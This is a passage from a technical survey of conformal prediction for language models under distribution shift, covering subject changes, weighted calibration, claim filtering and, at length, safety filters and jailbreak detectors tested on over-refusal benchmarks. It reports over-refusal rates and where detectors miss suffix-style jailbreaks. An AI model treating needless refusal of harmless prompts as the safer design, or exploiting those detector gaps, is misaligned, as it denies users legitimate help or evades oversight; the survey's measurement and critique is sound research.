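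The developer also has to choose the distance, but cannot tell from unlabelled inputs how far the scores of the true answers have moved. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the calibration data for sizeable groups of inputs with unusually high scores, and choosing a distance large enough to protect them. They call this a heuristic, since it assumes that future shifts will resemble differences already present in the data. For example, if the policy on lock-picking questions changes, data labelled under the old policy will not reflect the change.

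## Coverage of language-model answers when the subject changes

A deployed language model encounters new subjects far more often than fabricated peers. If a developer calibrates a threshold on psychology questions and users then ask about mathematics, the model may have less confidence in the right answers, and their nonconformity scores may rise above the threshold. Most measurements of this effect use exam questions. The proposed fixes either reject questions that look unfamiliar or reweight the calibration data.

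### What the guarantee covers

For a multiple-choice question, coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct option. An option's score is usually one minus the probability the model assigns to it. If the provider does not reveal probabilities, a developer can ask the same question many times and use the share of responses that choose an option in place of its probability.

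An open question has no fixed list of options, so the system samples several answers and keeps those that score well enough. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer partly by how many samples share its meaning and partly by its similarity to the other samples. Coverage then means at least one of the kept answers is acceptable.

A method that selects from sampled answers fails on any question for which no sample is acceptable, so its error rate cannot be lower than the share of such questions. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each question in MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with up to ten options per question. In the hardest subject, the correct option never appeared among the samples for 27 per cent of the questions. Some earlier methods drop these questions from the calibration set, which makes it easier than the set of questions the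 model receives in deployment. Wang and colleagues keep them and accept the resulting minimum error rate.

Conformal prediction can also calibrate the number of answers sampled from a model. The method counts how many samples each calibration question takes to reach an acceptable answer, and uses a high quantile of these counts for new questions. With a 10 per cent limit on failures, four models produced no acceptable answer for between 8 and 9 per cent of TriviaQA questions.

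The size of a set of sampled answers can mislead because many of the answers may mean the same thing. With ten samples per TriviaQA question, the sets for Qwen2.5-14B contained 9.2 answers on average, but only 1.03 after merging answers with the same meaning.

For long responses, the claim filter described earlier deletes doubtful claims, and coverage is the probability that no false claim remains. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) treats a response as the set of all statements that imply it. Deleting a claim makes the response less specific, which enlarges this set, just as adding options enlarges a prediction set. A response with no claims left is always covered.

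### Error rates within and across subjects

Wang and colleagues report error rates above the nominal limit even when calibration and test questions come from the same subject. They took up to 500 MMLU-Pro questions per subject, split them in half at random and repeated this 100 times. Their detailed results cover health and economics questions, two models (Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and nine error limits from 10 to 90 per cent. The average error rate exceeded the limit in nine of the 36 combinations. They see this as a sign that the data violate exchangeability.

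The excesses are too small to support that reading. The largest was 0.35 percentage points, for Qwen on health questions at a limit of 40 per cent. Error rates in that test had a standard deviation of 4.3 points between splits, so the average of 100 splits has a standard error of 0.43 points. All nine excesses are within one standard error. The variation between splits is also normal, since chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 4.4 points at this limit with 250 calibration and 250 test questions. Random halves of one subject are exchangeable by construction, so a real violation would have pointed to a bug.

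When the subject changes, the error rate can far exceed the chosen limit. Wang and colleagues set the limit for Llama-3.1-8B at 28 per cent, just above the lowest error rate achievable in the hardest subject. After calibration on psychology questions, the error rate exceeded this limit in most of the other 13 subjects and reached 83 per cent in mathematics. The larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did better, but after calibration on biology with a limit of 20 per cent, its error rate on chemistry questions was still 56 per cent.

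After calibration on psychology or biology, many prediction sets for other subjects were empty. These tests scored each option by its share of the sampled responses. In an easy subject the samples mostly agree, so the threshold probably kept only options with a large majority, and on a harder question no option may reach that majority. An empty set counts as an error, but the user can at least see that something is wrong, which isn't the case when the set contains one wrong option.

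The mechanism resembles what Ye and colleagues found among school mathematics problems, where a single threshold covered the hard problems far too rarely. When the subject changes, hard questions can go from a minority of those the model receives to all of them.

### Turning away unfamiliar questions

Wang and colleagues respond by testing each new question before answering it. They measure the model's uncertainty about a question by its predictive entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one option and grows as it spreads over more of them. The conformal p-value of a new question with entropy u is

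p = (1 + number of calibration questions with entropy of at least u) / (n + 1).

The system declines to answer if p is at or below a chosen level δ, here set equal to α. With 99 calibration questions and δ = 0.28, it declines whenever the new question's entropy is among the 28 highest of the 100. If the questions are exchangeable, the system declines to answer at most 28 per cent of them, by the same ranking argument that proves coverage. Without ties the share is exactly 28 per cent, even though nothing has changed between calibration and deployment.

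A second version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if the prediction set built from the other calibration questions contains its correct answer. Wang and colleagues also present the result as a valid p-value, but their proof fails. Leaving questions out of the count can only lower p, so the second version rejects at least as many questions as the first. If the 28 calibration questions with the highest entropy are exactly those whose sets miss the answer, none of them count, and the system rejects about 56 per cent of exchangeable questions.

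With calibration on psychology, the first version cut the error rate on mathematics questions from 83 to 15 per cent. The second version brought every pair of subjects under the limit. After calibration on psychology or biology, most of the other subjects then had no errors, and the average set contained one option. Because the limit allowed errors on 28 per cent of questions, this suggests that the test had let through mainly the easiest questions in those subjects. The paper does not report what share of questions the test rejected, so readers can't tell how much of the mathematics exam the system still answered.

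The ranking argument also does not prove coverage for the questions that remain. The test removes uncertain questions from the deployment data but leaves them in the calibration data, so the two are no longer exchangeable. It also measures only uncertainty. If all 50 responses to a mathematics question give the same wrong option, the entropy is zero and the question always passes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that two questions can have equal entropy even though the model answers only one correctly.

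### Weights from nearest neighbours

Reweighting tries to keep every question. An early version for language models worked on single tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, stored the model's internal state and the nonconformity score of the correct next token at each position in a calibration text. When the model generates new text, their method finds the 100 stored states closest to the current one and gives each the weight

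wₖ = exp(−dₖ²/τ),

where dₖ is the distance between the two states and τ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The method then computes the threshold in the way Barber and colleagues do for fixed weights, with a weight of 1 for the new token.

Ulmer and colleagues tested coverage by feeding each model a reference text and checking whether the prediction set contained the text's actual next token. The target coverage was 90 per cent. They compared their method with an existing one that sets a separate threshold for each band of output entropy. The models were small, with 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

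| Task | Coverage, neighbour weights | Share of vocabulary kept | Coverage, entropy bands | Share of vocabulary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, smaller model | 83.3% | 17% | 99.5% | 94% |
| German to English, larger model | 88.7% | 25% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Web text, smaller model | 94.3% | 17% | 99.1% | 90% |
| Web text, larger model | 95.4% | 20% | 99.1% | 88% |

The neighbour weights gave much smaller sets, but coverage in translation fell up to seven points short of the target, and tuning τ could not close the gap without making the sets trivially large. On web text, coverage exceeded the target even though the calibration text came from Wikipedia. When Ulmer and colleagues simulated a shift by adding random noise to the models' internal representations, the sets for web text grew and coverage stayed close to the target, but such noise is a poor substitute for a change of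 subject.

These similarity weights depend only on how close two inputs are, whereas likelihood ratios compare how common a kind of input is in deployment and in calibration. In the filter example, suppose the similarity weight is 1 between two prompts of the same kind and 0.5 between an ordinary prompt and an alarming-looking one. For a new alarming-looking prompt, the 80 per cent of calibration prompts that are ordinary still carry two-thirds of the total weight. The threshold for alarming-looking prompts might then pass 77 per cent of them, and the threshold for ordinary prompts might pass 93.5 per cent of those. Coverage on the system administrators' mix would be about 82 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent without weights and 90 per cent with likelihood ratios.

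If the similarity between different kinds were 0, each kind would have its own threshold, as in Mondrian calibration, and coverage would reach 90 per cent for any mix. Similarity weights can therefore work well when the neighbourhoods are narrow and still contain enough examples. But they do not guarantee nominal coverage in general, and Ulmer and colleagues concede that weights computed from the data do not meet the assumptions of Barber and colleagues' proof.

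### Weights for a whole new subject

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends that proof to weights computed from the data. The paper describes its weights as reflecting how close a calibration prompt is to the test prompt, but the algorithm estimates likelihood ratios between two collections of prompts.

1. Convert every calibration prompt, and every prompt in an unlabelled batch from the new subject, into an embedding.
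2. Train a classifier to tell the two collections apart, and convert its probabilities into estimated ratios ŵᵢ for the calibration prompts.
3. Set λ to the largest of these ratios.
4. Give each calibration score the share ŵᵢ/(ŵ₁ + … + ŵₙ + λ) of the total weight, and place the remaining share, λ/(ŵ₁ + … + ŵₙ + λ), at +∞.
5. Compute the weighted threshold from these shares as before, and use it for every prompt in the batch.

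This method differs from weighted conformal prediction only in using λ in place of the new prompt's own weight. That weight can be large enough to make the threshold infinite. In the earlier example of two collections that a classifier separates almost perfectly, a typical new prompt had a weight of 999, and the 1,000 calibration weights added up to about 11. With λ = 1, the share of the total weight at +∞ is about 8 per cent. This is below α = 0.1, so the threshold is finite, but it depends almost entirely on ten calibration prompts.

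If the ratios are correct and no new prompt has a weight above λ, this threshold is at least as high as the one from weighted conformal prediction, so the full guarantee carries over. The running example, where λ is 3.5, meets these conditions. The substitution loses the guarantee when the new prompt's weight is 999 and λ is 1, which is the situation it was meant for.

Lin and colleagues prove a different guarantee. It requires λ to be at least as large as every calibration weight, and the weights must not depend on the unknown answers in the new subject. It does not require correct ratios or covariate shift. Writing πᵢ for the share of calibration example i, S for the list of all scores and Sⁱ for the list after example i and the new example trade places, the theorem is

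coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ E[πᵢ · d(S, Sⁱ)],

where d is the total variation distance given the weights. This is Barber and colleagues' bound with an average over the random weights. Since the theorem allows any weights that satisfy these conditions, it also applies to nearest-neighbour weights with a fixed τ.

That generality makes the bound weak even when the ratios are exactly right. In the running example, a calibration prompt's kind can be identified from its weight. Swapping an ordinary calibration prompt with the new prompt therefore matters only when the new one looks alarming, which happens 70 per cent of the time. Swapping an alarming-looking one matters only when the new prompt is ordinary, which happens 30 per cent of the time. Ordinary prompts carry 0.3 of the weight and alarming-looking ones 0.7, so the loss can be as large as 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The theorem then guarantees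 48 per cent coverage, compared with 40 per cent for unweighted calibration, while actual coverage is 90 per cent. Overlap between the score distributions of the two kinds reduces the loss but does not remove it. The 90 per cent comes from Tibshirani and colleagues' proof, which uses the fact that the weights are likelihood ratios.

A second result does use similarity. It assumes that the distribution of an example's score depends only on its embedding and changes by at most L in total variation per unit of embedding distance, and that scores are independent given the embeddings. The loss of coverage is then at most 2L times the weighted average distance between the calibration embeddings and the new one. A developer does not know L. The bound is also above zero when there is no shift and no coverage is lost, because even two psychology questions have different embeddings.

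### Results on MMLU

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 six-option questions derived from the MMLU exam benchmark, covering 17 subjects. Using 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs. The nominal coverage level was 90 per cent.

With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below 90 per cent on some pairs, and for several models the median coverage was also below 90 per cent. The weighted method raised the median for every model and made severe shortfalls rarer. The prediction sets grew by what Lin and colleagues call a modest amount. Other embedding models, classifiers and scores gave similar results.

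Part of the gain may come from λ alone. If λ carries 5 per cent of the total weight, the threshold is at about the 94.7th percentile of the weighted scores instead of the 90th, even if the weights are random. When Lin and colleagues reduced λ below the largest weight, the sets shrank and coverage could again fall short for pairs of very different subjects. Raising λ above the largest weight made the sets grow quickly and added little coverage.

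They argue that the method does more than enlarge every set, because coverage rose most where ordinary conformal prediction had failed worst and hardly changed where it had worked. This pattern supports their argument but doesn't settle it, since coverage that is already high has little room to rise. Very different subjects are also easier for the classifier to separate, which concentrates the weight on fewer prompts and tends to increase λ's share. Comparing the method with an unweighted threshold that has the same share at +∞ would show how much the weights themselves contribute, but the study mainly compared it with ordinary conformal prediction.

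### Filtering claims while topics change

Claim filters have the same problem. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that their guarantee may not hold if the inputs change drastically. Changing the model can have the same effect. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a test in which the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test responses from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of responses without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high.

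*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for handling each new prompt in a stream where the topics keep changing and nobody checks the responses.

1. Maintain several estimates of the likelihood ratio between current and calibration prompts. They restart after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on prompts, so the short-lived ones adapt to sudden changes and the long-lived ones use more data.
2. Combine the estimates, giving more influence to those that have recently performed better.
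3. Use the combined ratio to compute the ordinary weighted threshold, with the new prompt's own share at +∞.
4. Delete every claim whose confidence is below the threshold.
5. Update all the estimates with the new prompt.

These weights are estimated likelihood ratios, and the theory relies on that. It assumes covariate shift, a bounded ratio, and a true ratio whose logarithm is a linear function of the features that the method uses. The estimated ratios must also not collapse towards zero. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the average error rate over T prompts differs from α by at most a quantity of order

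max{(V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of calibration examples and V adds up how much the distribution of inputs changes from each prompt to the next.

Hu and colleagues say that the bound approaches zero as T and n grow, but this is true only if the average change per prompt, V/T, also approaches zero. If topics keep changing at a steady rate, the first term never shrinks. If the distribution switches back and forth every √T prompts, the term is of order T^(−1/3), which is eight percentage points for 2,000 prompts, ignoring the unknown constants. The bound also applies to an average over time, so a month with too few errors can offset one with too many.

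The experiments used medical questions and short biographies, both answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They simulated changing traffic by making long answers or obscure people more common over the course of 2,000 prompts. The table shows the results for a gradual change, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. "Fixed weights" are ratios estimated once, in advance, from all the test prompts.

| Method | Medical: responses without false claims | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: responses without false claims | Biographies: claims kept |
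|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Conditional method of Cherian and colleagues | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| Fixed weights | 84.9% | 85.6% | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

CoFact came closest to the target on both datasets, and results were similar under three other patterns of change. On the medical questions, it raised the share of responses without false claims by 8.4 points but also deleted about 20 per cent more of the claims. On the biographies, there was little room for improvement because a single threshold fell only 1.6 points short of the target.

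The conditional method's coverage on biographies fell almost 18 points short, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that guarantees for groups are not enough when data shift. But the shift is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, because it lowered coverage by 1.6 points with a single threshold. The way they set up the conditional method may be partly responsible.

It is also unclear how much CoFact gains from following the changes. In a further test, the medical prompts differed from the calibration prompts but did not change over time. Fixed weights should do well there, but they reached only 85.9 per cent and kept 86 per cent of claims, while CoFact reached 90.4 per cent and kept 71 per cent. With no change to follow, the difference must come from something else, such as how the two methods estimate the ratio. The simulations also favour CoFact because the researchers resampled prompts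 with probabilities whose logarithm was linear in a few features, the form of shift that CoFact's estimator assumes.

A test on real traffic avoids that advantage. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,450 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, choosing only questions that Wikipedia could answer. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. Coverage stayed below the 90 per cent target for most of the test period with both a single threshold and the conditional method. CoFact also fell short for the first 50 prompts but came close to the target after about 150. These figures are averages over a moving window of about 100 prompts, so chance alone gives them a standard deviation of three percentage points. Hu and colleagues show that the topics changed over time, but this does not establish whether similar prompts kept the same risk of false claims,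 as covariate shift requires.

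## Safety filters calibrated on ordinary instructions and tested on over-refusal prompts

In the running example, one threshold passes 95 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts and 70 per cent of harmless prompts that look alarming. Those figures are invented. A researcher could get real ones by setting a conformal threshold on an instruction dataset, such as Alpaca or Dolly, and measuring coverage on an over-refusal benchmark, such as XSTest or OR-Bench. A limited search found no published study that does this, though one may exist. The closest studies use different calibration data, different test data or a threshold that is not conformal, so they only suggest how large the gap might be.

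### What the two kinds of data contain

Developers train assistants on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of instructions. Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model write the roughly 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, modelled on 175 that people had written. Employees of Databricks, a software company, wrote the roughly 15,000 instructions and answers in Dolly. Most of the prompts ask for things like summaries, lists and explanations, and few mention anything dangerous.

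XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten features that might trigger a wrongful refusal. One feature is a word with a second, violent meaning, as in "How do I kill a Python process?" Another 200 prompts look similar but are unsafe.

OR-Bench is far larger because language models wrote its roughly 80,000 harmless prompts. According to aiXamine's *OR Bench*, each prompt belongs to a category named after the theme that might mislead a model, such as deception or harassment. The researchers put about 1,000 of the prompts in a hard subset because leading models refused them. A filter that reacts to the same wording as those models will block many of these prompts, so its false-positive rate on the subset partly results from how the researchers selected them.

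Writing and screening prompts automatically also leaves errors in the labels. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, by tairc, reports that OR-Bench's creators acknowledge some ambiguous or even toxic prompts may have passed the screening. If 3 per cent of the supposedly harmless prompts were really harmful, a perfect filter would appear to have a false-positive rate of 3 per cent.

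Unnoticed harmful prompts in the calibration set have the opposite effect, because they raise the threshold. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) warns that five ordinary datasets, including Dolly, may contain a few unsafe queries. With 1,000 calibration prompts and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 991st smallest score. If ten of those prompts were harmful and had the highest scores, the threshold would exceed the score of every harmless calibration prompt.

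### Why ordinary instructions give a low threshold

At α = 0.01, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring 1 per cent of the calibration prompts, and when the prompts are ordinary instructions, even these can score very low. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that estimates the probability that a prompt is an attack. On 2,000 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for comparing assistants, the median score was 0.0003, the 99th percentile was 0.0087 and the maximum was 0.027, well below the filter's default cut-off of 0.25.

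A conformal threshold set on these prompts at α = 0.01 would be about 0.0087. The filter would block a harmless prompt with a score of 0.02, even though that score means only a 2 per cent chance of an attack. Conformal calibration could not produce the default cut-off from these data at any α, because the threshold is always either one of the calibration scores or infinite.

Setting a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent can therefore make a filter stricter. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, one version of the guardrail flagged an average of 0.08 per cent of queries across the five ordinary datasets. Recalibrating it on such data at α = 0.01 would let it flag about 12 times as many. The additional blocks would fall on the most alarming-looking prompts in the calibration data, and would mostly affect users who send many prompts like them.

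Alarming wording raises scores because many detectors react to it more than to intent. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which presents a detector called MTK, notes that safety-related keywords can make harmless requests look risky both to language models and to the detectors that protect them. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, cite a result by Schwarz on detectors that read a model's internal activity. When harmful and harmless prompts were about the same topic, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one only 59 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

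A low false-positive rate on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on over-refusal prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares several defences for diffusion language models, which refine a whole response at once instead of writing it word by word. With two existing defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, the model refused less than 1 per cent of questions on science, mathematics and programming, but 20.6 and 28.3 per cent of XSTest prompts. Without any defence, it refused 12.2 per cent of the XSTest prompts. With the paper's own method, ReFuse, it refused 0.74 per cent of the ordinary questions and 15.6 per cent of the XSTest prompts.

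These figures count every refusal, including those the model would have made without a defence, so a filter's coverage gap has to be measured on the filter's own decisions. For ReFuse, the defence raises the refusal rate on XSTest by a net of only about three percentage points.

### Dolly thresholds on real users' prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds on 200 Dolly prompts and applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users, 500 from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat. Four of their detectors check a language model's internal state for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's safety training. A fifth uses only perplexity, a measure of how unusual the text is. They ran each detector with four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

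The target false-positive rate was 5 per cent. With Llama-2, MTK's rate on other Dolly prompts was close to that target. On ToxicChat, its rate was between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent, depending on the chat model, so coverage was 72.8 to 88.4 per cent instead of the nominal 95 per cent. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded the target.

Tehabsim and colleagues used the plain 95 per cent quantile of the Dolly scores, without the "+1" correction used in conformal prediction. With 200 prompts, that quantile is at about the 190th smallest score, while the conformal threshold is the 191st. Using the plain quantile lowers coverage on Dolly prompts by only about half a percentage point, so a conformal threshold would probably have failed in much the same way.

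Chance is also a poor explanation. With so few calibration prompts, it could plausibly produce a measured rate of up to about 9 per cent without a shift, but most combinations exceeded that. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number.

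The design of some detectors probably widened the gap. MTK compares each new prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless (300 from Dolly, 300 from Alpaca and 200 from OR-Bench). The linear probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal activity, was trained on the same prompts. The calibration prompts were not among these, but they came from a source that the detectors already treated as typical of harmless text, so their scores and the resulting threshold were low. The reference prompts can't explain the whole gap, because perplexity doesn't use them and still had a false-positive rate of 12.2 to 17.4 per cent on ToxicChat.

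Thresholds set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered MTK's rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2 and 5.4 per cent. But the higher thresholds let more attacks through. The table shows this for the linear probe, with detection averaged over 12 types of jailbreak.

| Chat model | Harmless ToxicChat prompts blocked, Dolly threshold | Harmless ToxicChat prompts blocked, ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
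|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 4.0% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 3.0% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 2.8% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | about 5% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A developer who tested only on Dolly would thus overestimate the detector. It would seem to catch 95 per cent of attacks on Llama-2 at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, but catching the same share on real traffic raises that rate to almost 20 per cent.

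Detection can also drop very suddenly for a single type of attack. With MTK on Llama-2, a threshold that blocked 7.6 per cent of harmless ToxicChat prompts caught all attacks that add a particular kind of suffix to a harmful request. A slightly higher threshold, which blocked 5.4 per cent of the harmless prompts, caught only 11.4 per cent of these attacks. At a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6 per cent of attacks on average.

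ToxicChat and WildChat contain whatever users asked, so this experiment tests a move from written instructions to real traffic. Prompts chosen for their alarming wording could produce a larger gap. Tehabsim and colleagues list OR-Bench as a control set of difficult harmless prompts but report no false-positive rate on it. Such a rate might be misleadingly low for MTK and the linear probe, because both use OR-Bench prompts as examples of harmless text.

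### Other changes of source and wording

The email experiment by Bista and colleagues used a true conformal threshold and a simpler shift. BERT's false-positive rate was 2.1 per cent against a target of 1 per cent when the threshold was calibrated on Enron emails and tested on SpamAssassin emails, but that result rests on about 17 blocked messages. GPT-4o gives firmer evidence for the reverse shift. With a threshold calibrated on SpamAssassin, it blocked 1.7 per cent of 3,110 legitimate Enron emails, or about 53 messages where the target allowed 31. With a threshold calibrated on Enron, it blocked 0.1 per cent of the same emails.

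GPT-4o's coarse scores probably contributed to this jump, since a small change in the threshold can reclassify many emails with the same score at once. When Bista and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on Enron and tested it on SpamAssassin, it blocked no legitimate emails.

Classifiers that judge images together with text can show a larger gap. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set on the UnsafeBench benchmark for a 5 per cent false-positive rate gave about 6 per cent on new examples from UnsafeBench and 16.2 to 17.4 per cent on another benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench.

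Rewording prompts from the same source can also weaken a detector. Mishra and colleagues rewrote existing harmful and harmless requests with surface changes, persuasive framing or wrappers typical of jailbreaks. On the rewritten prompts, a simple classifier based on word counts separated harmful from harmless better than Latent Guard, a detector that uses a model's internal activity, for all 15 models they tested. This comparison measures how well the detectors rank prompts, not the coverage gap at a fixed threshold. The rewrites imitate the style of an attack, whereas most XSTest prompts are short, plain questions, so a filter could do badly on one kind and well on the other.

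### Calibrating on alarming-looking prompts

A developer could set the threshold using only harmless prompts that look alarming, rather than ordinary instructions. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RISA*, a system that checks a language model's answers. A linear probe and fixed rules score each prompt. If the score is above a conformal threshold and the model has answered, the system replaces the answer with a refusal.

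They set this threshold on 75 harmless but sensitive prompts at α = 0.05. The system acts only if a prompt scores above the third-highest calibration score, so the false-positive rate is at most 3/76, or 3.9 per cent, when new harmless prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts. They then tested the system on 200 OR-Bench prompts and 100 safe prompts from XSTest.

Chang and colleagues do not report the false-positive rate at the conformal thresholds for these 300 prompts, but at a common cut-off of 0.70 the probe flagged 10 per cent of them for Qwen2.5-3B, 7 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B and 9 per cent for Qwen3-4B. The conformal thresholds for these models were 0.63, 0.69 and 0.70, so the probe would flag at least as many prompts at those thresholds. Its false-positive rates were therefore at least about two to five percentage points above the nominal 5 per cent. The full system may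 differ slightly because its rules decide some cases before the probe does.

The excess suggests that the shift raised the rate, but 75 calibration prompts are too few to establish this. Even without a shift, the measured rate would vary around 3.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, mostly because the calibration set is small. The results for the three models also aren't independent, because all three thresholds came from the same calibration prompts.

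The system wrongly refused between 1 and 12 per cent of the harmless prompts that a model had initially answered, depending on the model and the benchmark.

In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi gives each prompt its own threshold. He took 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench's hard subset and ran paraphrases of them through five widely used classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5 and 92 per cent of the paraphrases.

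His method assumes that harmless paraphrases of a prompt are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. After calibration, false-positive rates fell to between 11 and 23 per cent. Detection also fell on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. The five classifiers had caught between 36 and 100 per cent of these requests before calibration, but afterwards four caught only 10 to 14 per cent and Llama Guard 4 caught 42 per cent.

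The abstract does not state the nominal level, so these rates can't be converted into coverage gaps. But it describes detection of 10 to 14 per cent as close to a structural floor, which suggests a level of around 10 per cent. A test that could not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones would still reject prompts at about its nominal error rate.

We would expect low detection if the threshold for a harmful prompt comes from paraphrases of that prompt. The paraphrases are just as harmful, so if a classifier's scores depend only on meaning, they will all be similar and the original will not stand out. Punjabi therefore proposes the method for finding classifiers whose scores depend on wording. Using it as a filter would remove false positives, but also most of the protection against harmful prompts.

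The exchangeability of paraphrases is also doubtful. If it held and no scores tied, the rank of a prompt among its paraphrases would be uniformly distributed. Punjabi found that the ranks were clearly not uniform for any of the five classifiers. Ties may explain some of this, but paraphrases written by a model may also differ systematically from questions written by people.

### Whether weights could close the gap

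Weighting needs calibration prompts that resemble those in deployment. Suppose 10 of 1,000 Dolly calibration prompts look alarming, and every prompt in the over-refusal benchmark does. The correct weights are 100 for each of the 10 alarming-looking prompts and 0 for the other 990, so the effective sample size is 10. A new benchmark prompt has 100/1,100 of the total weight, or about 9 per cent. At α = 0.1 the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, and at α = 0.05 it is infinite.

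This example is optimistic because it assumes the ten alarming-looking Dolly prompts resemble those in the benchmark. A prompt that plays on the two meanings of "kill" may have no close counterpart in Dolly, in which case no weights can help. A classifier used to estimate the weights may also separate the two collections by length and style alone.

A classifier that separates the two data sources is also a poor test for a coverage gap. Bista and colleagues found that a simple text classifier could identify the source of an email with 97.7 per cent accuracy, and weights estimated from it would probably be extreme. Yet Claude's false-positive rate stayed below its 1 per cent target in both directions, so weighting would have had little to correct for Claude.

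Weighting is more promising for the move from Dolly to ToxicChat, because many of ToxicChat's real prompts probably resemble Dolly's written instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues did not try it. They had labels for ToxicChat prompts and could calibrate on those prompts directly, which is simpler and requires no likelihood ratio. Weights would be useful to a developer who has a log of real prompts but cannot label them.

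Weighting also requires choosing a target distribution. A threshold weighted towards XSTest is meant to give 90 per cent coverage on XSTest, which has exactly 25 prompts for each of its ten features. No group of users sends that mix, and the threshold would be too loose for users who rarely send prompts that look alarming.

### Who assigns the category

Mondrian calibration doesn't require choosing a target mix, but the filter needs a rule that sorts each prompt into a category as it arrives. "Comes from XSTest" can't be a category, because real prompts carry no such label. A developer could use a list of keywords or a trained classifier. The guarantee holds within each category even if the rule is inaccurate, as long as the prompts in that category are exchangeable with those used to calibrate it. An inaccurate rule makes this condition harder to meet, because the kinds of prompts in a category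 can change as traffic changes.

Suppose a keyword rule flags 80 per cent of alarming-looking prompts and 5 per cent of ordinary ones, and the developer sets separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged prompts. In the running example, alarming-looking prompts make up 5 per cent of the unflagged harmless prompts during calibration and 33 per cent in deployment. If the threshold for unflagged prompts passes 91.5 per cent of ordinary prompts and 61.5 per cent of alarming-looking ones, coverage in that category falls from 90 to about 82 per cent. The flagged category changes less, and its coverage might be about 88 per cent. Total coverage would then be about 85 per cent, at least halfway from the 77.5 per cent of a single threshold to the 90 per cent of perfect sorting.

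*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier's estimated probabilities to decide which source an input belongs to. One of its algorithms guarantees marginal coverage if the classifier is multicalibrated, which means that its probabilities match the true frequencies within many overlapping groups of inputs. Another requires only multiaccuracy, a weaker condition in which the errors average to zero within each group. Even multiaccuracy is hard to check for prompts from a source absent from the classifier's training data.

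Dolly would also supply too few alarming-looking prompts. A finite threshold at α = 0.05 requires at least 19. If 1 per cent of Dolly's prompts look alarming, finding 19 would take about 1,900 prompts on average. Finding the 200 used in the running example would take about 20,000, more than Dolly contains. A developer would have to get them from another dataset, and OR-Bench is an obvious candidate.

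The threshold for that category would then be valid for prompts like those in OR-Bench, but not necessarily for the narrower range of questions that the system administrators ask. RISA's threshold, for example, came from one set of sensitive prompts, and its false-positive rate on OR-Bench and XSTest was probably above the target.

Public benchmarks are also fixed and freely available, so newer models may have trained on their prompts, a weakness that *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) emphasises. If a filter has learned that the XSTest prompts are harmless, its pass rate on XSTest will be higher than on similar new prompts. SSP-Bench generates new prompts by finding benign Wikipedia material close to sensitive subjects, having a model write questions about it, and checking that the questions are safe. It then favours questions that many models refuse or on which models disagree.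 This selection makes the questions useful for comparing models, but the share that a filter passes is no better as an estimate of coverage on real traffic.

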